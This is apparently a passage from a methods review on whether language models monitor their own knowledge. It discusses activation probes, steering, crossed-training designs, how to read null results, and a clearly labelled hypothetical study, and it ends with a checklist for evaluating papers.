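Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector exceeds a threshold. The rule could detect injected concepts reliably without monitoring them as such. They therefore say that even a model that passed their test with injected thoughts and manipulated prompts would not have met the second-order condition.

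The threshold rule is also a problem for an argument by Lindsey, who concedes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that his experiments did not show metacognitive representations directly. He argues that an injected thought about dogs can't by itself lead a model to say "yes" when asked whether it notices anything unexpected, and that the model must first have represented the fact that something unusual was happening. But the threshold rule would also print "yes", and it could be said to represent the activation as unusual only in a very weak sense.

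The second and third steps seem right, as long as "available in the input" means available to a predictor of limited power. The first step is a choice of definition, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by inference, the same way they know other people's. Others think we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. On these views, a model that worked out whether it knew an answer by trying to produce one might well count as introspecting.

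### Whether using the signal is enough

The best reply challenges the fourth step. A signal doesn't represent the model's knowledge state just because the two vary together. But if the signal follows that state while the question stays the same, and the model uses it to decide whether to answer, it isn't obvious what else monitoring would involve. A model could find out whether it knows an answer by trying to retrieve it, without keeping a separate record of what it knows.

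The comparison with sentiment analysis is also weaker here because a model's ability to retrieve an answer, and the decision that depends on it, are facts about the model, whereas sentiment is a fact about the review.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide some of the best evidence for this kind of use. They gave four models 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four answer options, and recorded how confident each model was in its choice. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. After controlling for question difficulty, the earlier confidence predicted abstention, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's meaning (measured with a sentence encoder) or of how well the question matched text retrieved from outside sources. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a "high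 confidence" direction to the activations made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

However, the steering result is partly built into the method. To find the direction, the team ranked questions by

m = (confidence in the best answer) − (confidence in abstaining)

and subtracted the average activation for low values of m from that for high values. The direction therefore contains some of the decision to abstain, and pushing against that decision will naturally change it. A direction based on knowledge in the crossed design would avoid this.

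Their control for difficulty is also weak. They measure difficulty by the share of 20 attempts in which GPT-4o answered correctly. For the other three models, this reflects which questions are hard for GPT-4o, and for GPT-4o itself, it includes part of the knowledge state. They also told the models that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model might therefore abstain because it classifies the question as faulty, which *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats as separate from whether an answer is right. The results still make it likely that models use some form of confidence when they abstain. The researchers acknowledge that this confidence may come directly from generating the answer, which would make it first-order.

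*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) takes from the psychologists Nelson and Narens the point that a system can monitor itself without acting on the result, or control its behaviour without monitoring. A model that declines every question about obscure people would be controlling its behaviour without monitoring. So whether a model abstains when it should doesn't show whether it has a monitoring representation.

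Singh and colleagues want evidence that the signal is separate from the process it is supposed to monitor. They point out that two people can do equally well on a task even when one person's confidence is a much better guide to their accuracy, and that disrupting certain prefrontal regions can impair confidence judgements without impairing performance. They would look for a similar split in models, or for an intervention that disrupts only the second-order representation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) calls the alternative "first-order leakage", in which a changed state affects the report directly and no other part of the computation reads it. The paper argues that behaviour alone can't fully distinguish the two, although varying the size of the change can help.

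Someone who favours the reply would accept less evidence, namely an AUROC above 0.5 in the crossed design with familiarity equalized and evidence that changing the signal changes the decision to answer. They should give up the claim if the signal followed familiarity, or if the model made the same decisions without the signal.

One experiment could satisfy both sides. A researcher would take the two crossed copies, remove the signal at the end of each question, and ask each question twice, once requiring an answer and once allowing the model to decline. If the required answers stay as accurate as before but the model no longer declines the questions it can't answer, then the signal is separate from recall and the model uses it.

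If accuracy falls as well, Singh and colleagues could say that the researcher has only found recall, while the other side could say that recall serves as the monitoring. They would then disagree mainly about what counts as monitoring. This hardly matters to someone who just wants a model to decline at the right times. But we defined a monitoring representation at the start as distinct from the knowledge state, so claiming to have found one requires separating the two.

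### What a model represents and what it reports

A probe can decode information that the model is unable to report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, from November 2026, compared probe decoding with the model's own reports at different points in the training of OLMo 3 32B, a model with public checkpoints. Each prompt contained nine numbered sentences. The researchers added a vector to the activations of every word in one sentence and asked the model which sentence they had altered. On the same trials, they tested whether a linear probe could identify the sentence from the activation at the position where the model would answer.

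| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing gives 11.1%, so early in training the model couldn't report something that a probe could read almost perfectly. The probe reached 37.2% before training, when the weights were random, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled its labels. An untrained network has nothing to monitor, so this kind of decodability can't be evidence of monitoring.

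The experiment tests whether the model can locate a disturbance, not whether it knows an answer, and the disturbance was four times as large as a typical activation. The model's score also depends heavily on the setting. The released model's accuracy was only 37.7% when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0. Still, the result from the untrained network suggests an easy control for correctness probes. One can train a probe on the activations of a randomly initialised copy to predict the real model's successes, and any accuracy the probe achieves must come from the text.

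Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, changes models' use of the information they represent. He tested six base models and their post-trained versions, partly on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in every base model. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.80 (an AUROC of about 0.71), and Apertus's had a d′ of −0.88 (about 0.27), meaning that Apertus leaned towards "true" more for the false statements than for the true ones. The first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, raised these d′ values to 3.36 and 4.54 (the maximum), while the probes stayed at the maximum throughout.

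Post-training can also make answers worse. When Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered the d′ of their answers by an average of 0.34, although probes could still tell the texts apart. He then fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. On a separate set of newspaper texts, d′ was 2.18 with the articles and −0.06 without them. On chat messages, it fell from 0.04 to −0.58, while the probe did about as well as before. The model had learned to use signs of AI writing in news that are misleading in chats.

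Post-training can change a model's representation of the text as well as its answer. Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another. From about the middle layers onward, the activations after the text carried most or all of the change. In lower layers, the representation of the text sometimes contributed too. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations of the negated statement at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

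These judgements are about a text, not about what the model knows, and for authorship, classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. But a model that reports badly on its knowledge may likewise still represent what it knows, and training that improves its reports may just teach it to use a signal it already had. That could explain some of the improvement Park and colleagues got by training a model on trivia. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests checking whether such reports rely on private information by training a different model to predict them.

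### Steering and erasing a probe's direction

A probe can rely on features that the model hardly uses. To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, researchers can add to the activation along that direction (steering) or erase that direction from the activation. If the output changes more than it does after equally large changes along random directions, the probe's direction affects behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B into simpler features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

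A failed attempt at steering is weaker evidence, because a good probe may depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one number in the activation is the concept plus noise and another is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise. Steering along that direction also lowers the second number, which doesn't affect the concept and may disturb something else.

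Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this kind of mismatch. They compared directions ranging from one close to the best probe to the difference between the two classes' average activations, while holding side effects on unrelated text equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in averages than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. But *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which studied whether users wanted feedback, found that the difference in averages failed to steer the model, while a probe's weights at a later layer succeeded. Both kinds of direction are therefore worth trying before concluding that a model ignores a signal.

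Even successful steering doesn't necessarily show that a direction helps a model recognise what it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Abstention rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, where the model rarely repeated its wrong answer, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. A general push towards "I don't know" would have the same effect, because the uncertain cases are presumably closer to the point where the model declines anyway.

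The crossed copies allow a more specific test. The researcher would take the copy that hasn't learned Tolvik's birthplace and set its signal to the value in the copy that has. If the first copy then makes up a city instead of declining, the signal affects whether the copy answers but doesn't supply the answer. That would be good evidence against the recall explanation.

Information may survive elsewhere in the activation after a direction is erased, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model never used it. The choice of direction can also overfit. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that removing three directions out of 4,096 lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%. When the directions came from one half of the data and the test from the other, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points.

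### Reading a null result

A probe that finds nothing after the controls doesn't rule out a remaining signal, because the study may be too small to detect one. Researchers should therefore report a confidence interval and not just a failure to reach significance. They can also plant an artificial signal in the activations and check that their method detects it. As *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* points out, this check only sets a limit for signals of the chosen strength and direction.

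The controls may also have removed the signal. Kirin compared his early probe with a baseline that used the length and token probabilities of each finished answer, and how often other attempts at the same question agreed with it. The probe added nothing measurable to this baseline. But attempts agree partly because the model knows the answer, so the probe may still have contained information about knowledge, even though it isn't useful to someone who can wait for several answers. Even among answers that all the other readable attempts agreed with, the probe separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69, though only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong.

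When two models succeed on many of the same questions, comparing them can miss a weak private signal, as Ashuach and colleagues suspected. If self-probes and external probes do equally well, that is therefore more convincing evidence against such a signal when the models often succeed on different questions.

The probe may have the wrong form. A linear probe at the last token can miss a signal that is at another position or that reverses between topics. Laubrock found such a reversal when he applied probes trained on newspaper texts to chat messages. In the Gemma 3 models, the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5. Testing each topic separately and trying a small neural network would help catch such cases. Checking that the probe fits its training data is also important because, as the paper on answer decodability points out,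 a probe that fails to train is not evidence that the signal is absent.

If none of these problems applies, the most likely explanation is that there is no signal. Even then, the conclusion covers only signals above a certain strength that the tested probes could read at the tested layers and positions.

### An invented study

In a hypothetical study, a team trains a linear probe on a model's activations at the end of trivia questions. It tests the probe on 400 matched pairs of known and unknown questions, on which the text baselines score 0.50. It then trains two crossed copies of the model on facts about invented people. Each copy learns one of two facts about every person and is also trained on sentences that mention the other fact without revealing it. Finally, the team applies the probe, which was trained only on real trivia, to 800 questions that exactly one copy can answer.

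| Result | AUROC | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on ordinary questions | 0.82 | The activations predict whether the model will be right |
| Text only, same questions | 0.76 | An observer without the activations can predict this nearly as well |
| Probe on matched questions | 0.60 | The probe detects something beyond the features on which the questions match |
| Probe in the crossed design, with familiarity equalized | 0.58 | The activations depend on whether this copy has learned this fact |

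The difference between 0.82 and 0.76 would be a poor estimate of self-monitoring. If we use the d′ conversion and assume independence, the part of the probe's success that the text doesn't explain would have an AUROC of about 0.72. On the matched questions, the AUROC is only 0.60. Much of the gap between 0.72 and 0.60 is probably difficulty that the text baseline missed, though matching also changes which questions are in the test.

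With 400 pairs, 0.60 is about five standard errors above chance, but it could still come from unmeasured difficulty, which a larger sample wouldn't remove.

The crossed result is the smallest of the four but by far the most informative, because neither the text nor familiarity can easily explain it. It is more than five standard errors above chance by the usual formula. The team should still resample by person to get a proper confidence interval, and repeat the training with a new pair of copies.

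An AUROC of 0.58 also makes the signal look weaker than it may be. Most of the variation in the probe's scores may come from differences between questions, which both copies share. If ρ is the correlation between the copies' scores on the same question, and the scores are normal with equal variance, the chance that the copy that knows the answer gets the higher score is

P = Φ(d′ / √(2(1 − ρ)))

An AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a d′ of 0.286. If ρ is 0.8, P is about 0.67, so the probe would pick the right copy for two questions in three.

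The team could fairly write that, before the model begins to answer, its activations contain a signal of whether it has learned a particular fact. This doesn't show that the model monitors its own knowledge, because the probe may be detecting recall or the answer itself. The team also couldn't say how much of the original 0.82 comes from this signal, since facts learned from a few synthetic texts may leave a weaker signal than facts learned in the original training, or a different one.

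### A checklist for judging a paper

- Would the labels change if a different model answered the questions, and did a person check some of the grades?
- How well does a strong text baseline predict the same labels, and how much do the activations add to it?
- Do the controls measure how common each *fact* is, or only how famous its subject is? How reliable are those measures?
- If the paper compares models, does it report the absolute AUROCs and test a third model?
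- Did the researchers change what the model knows while the question stayed the same? Did familiarity stay the same too?
- Could the probe be reading the answer, or how strongly the model recalls it?
- Does changing the signal affect whether the model answers, without affecting how accurate it is when it has to?
- If the result is null, could the method have found a signal of a realistic size?
- Does the conclusion rest on the strictest control or on the highest score?
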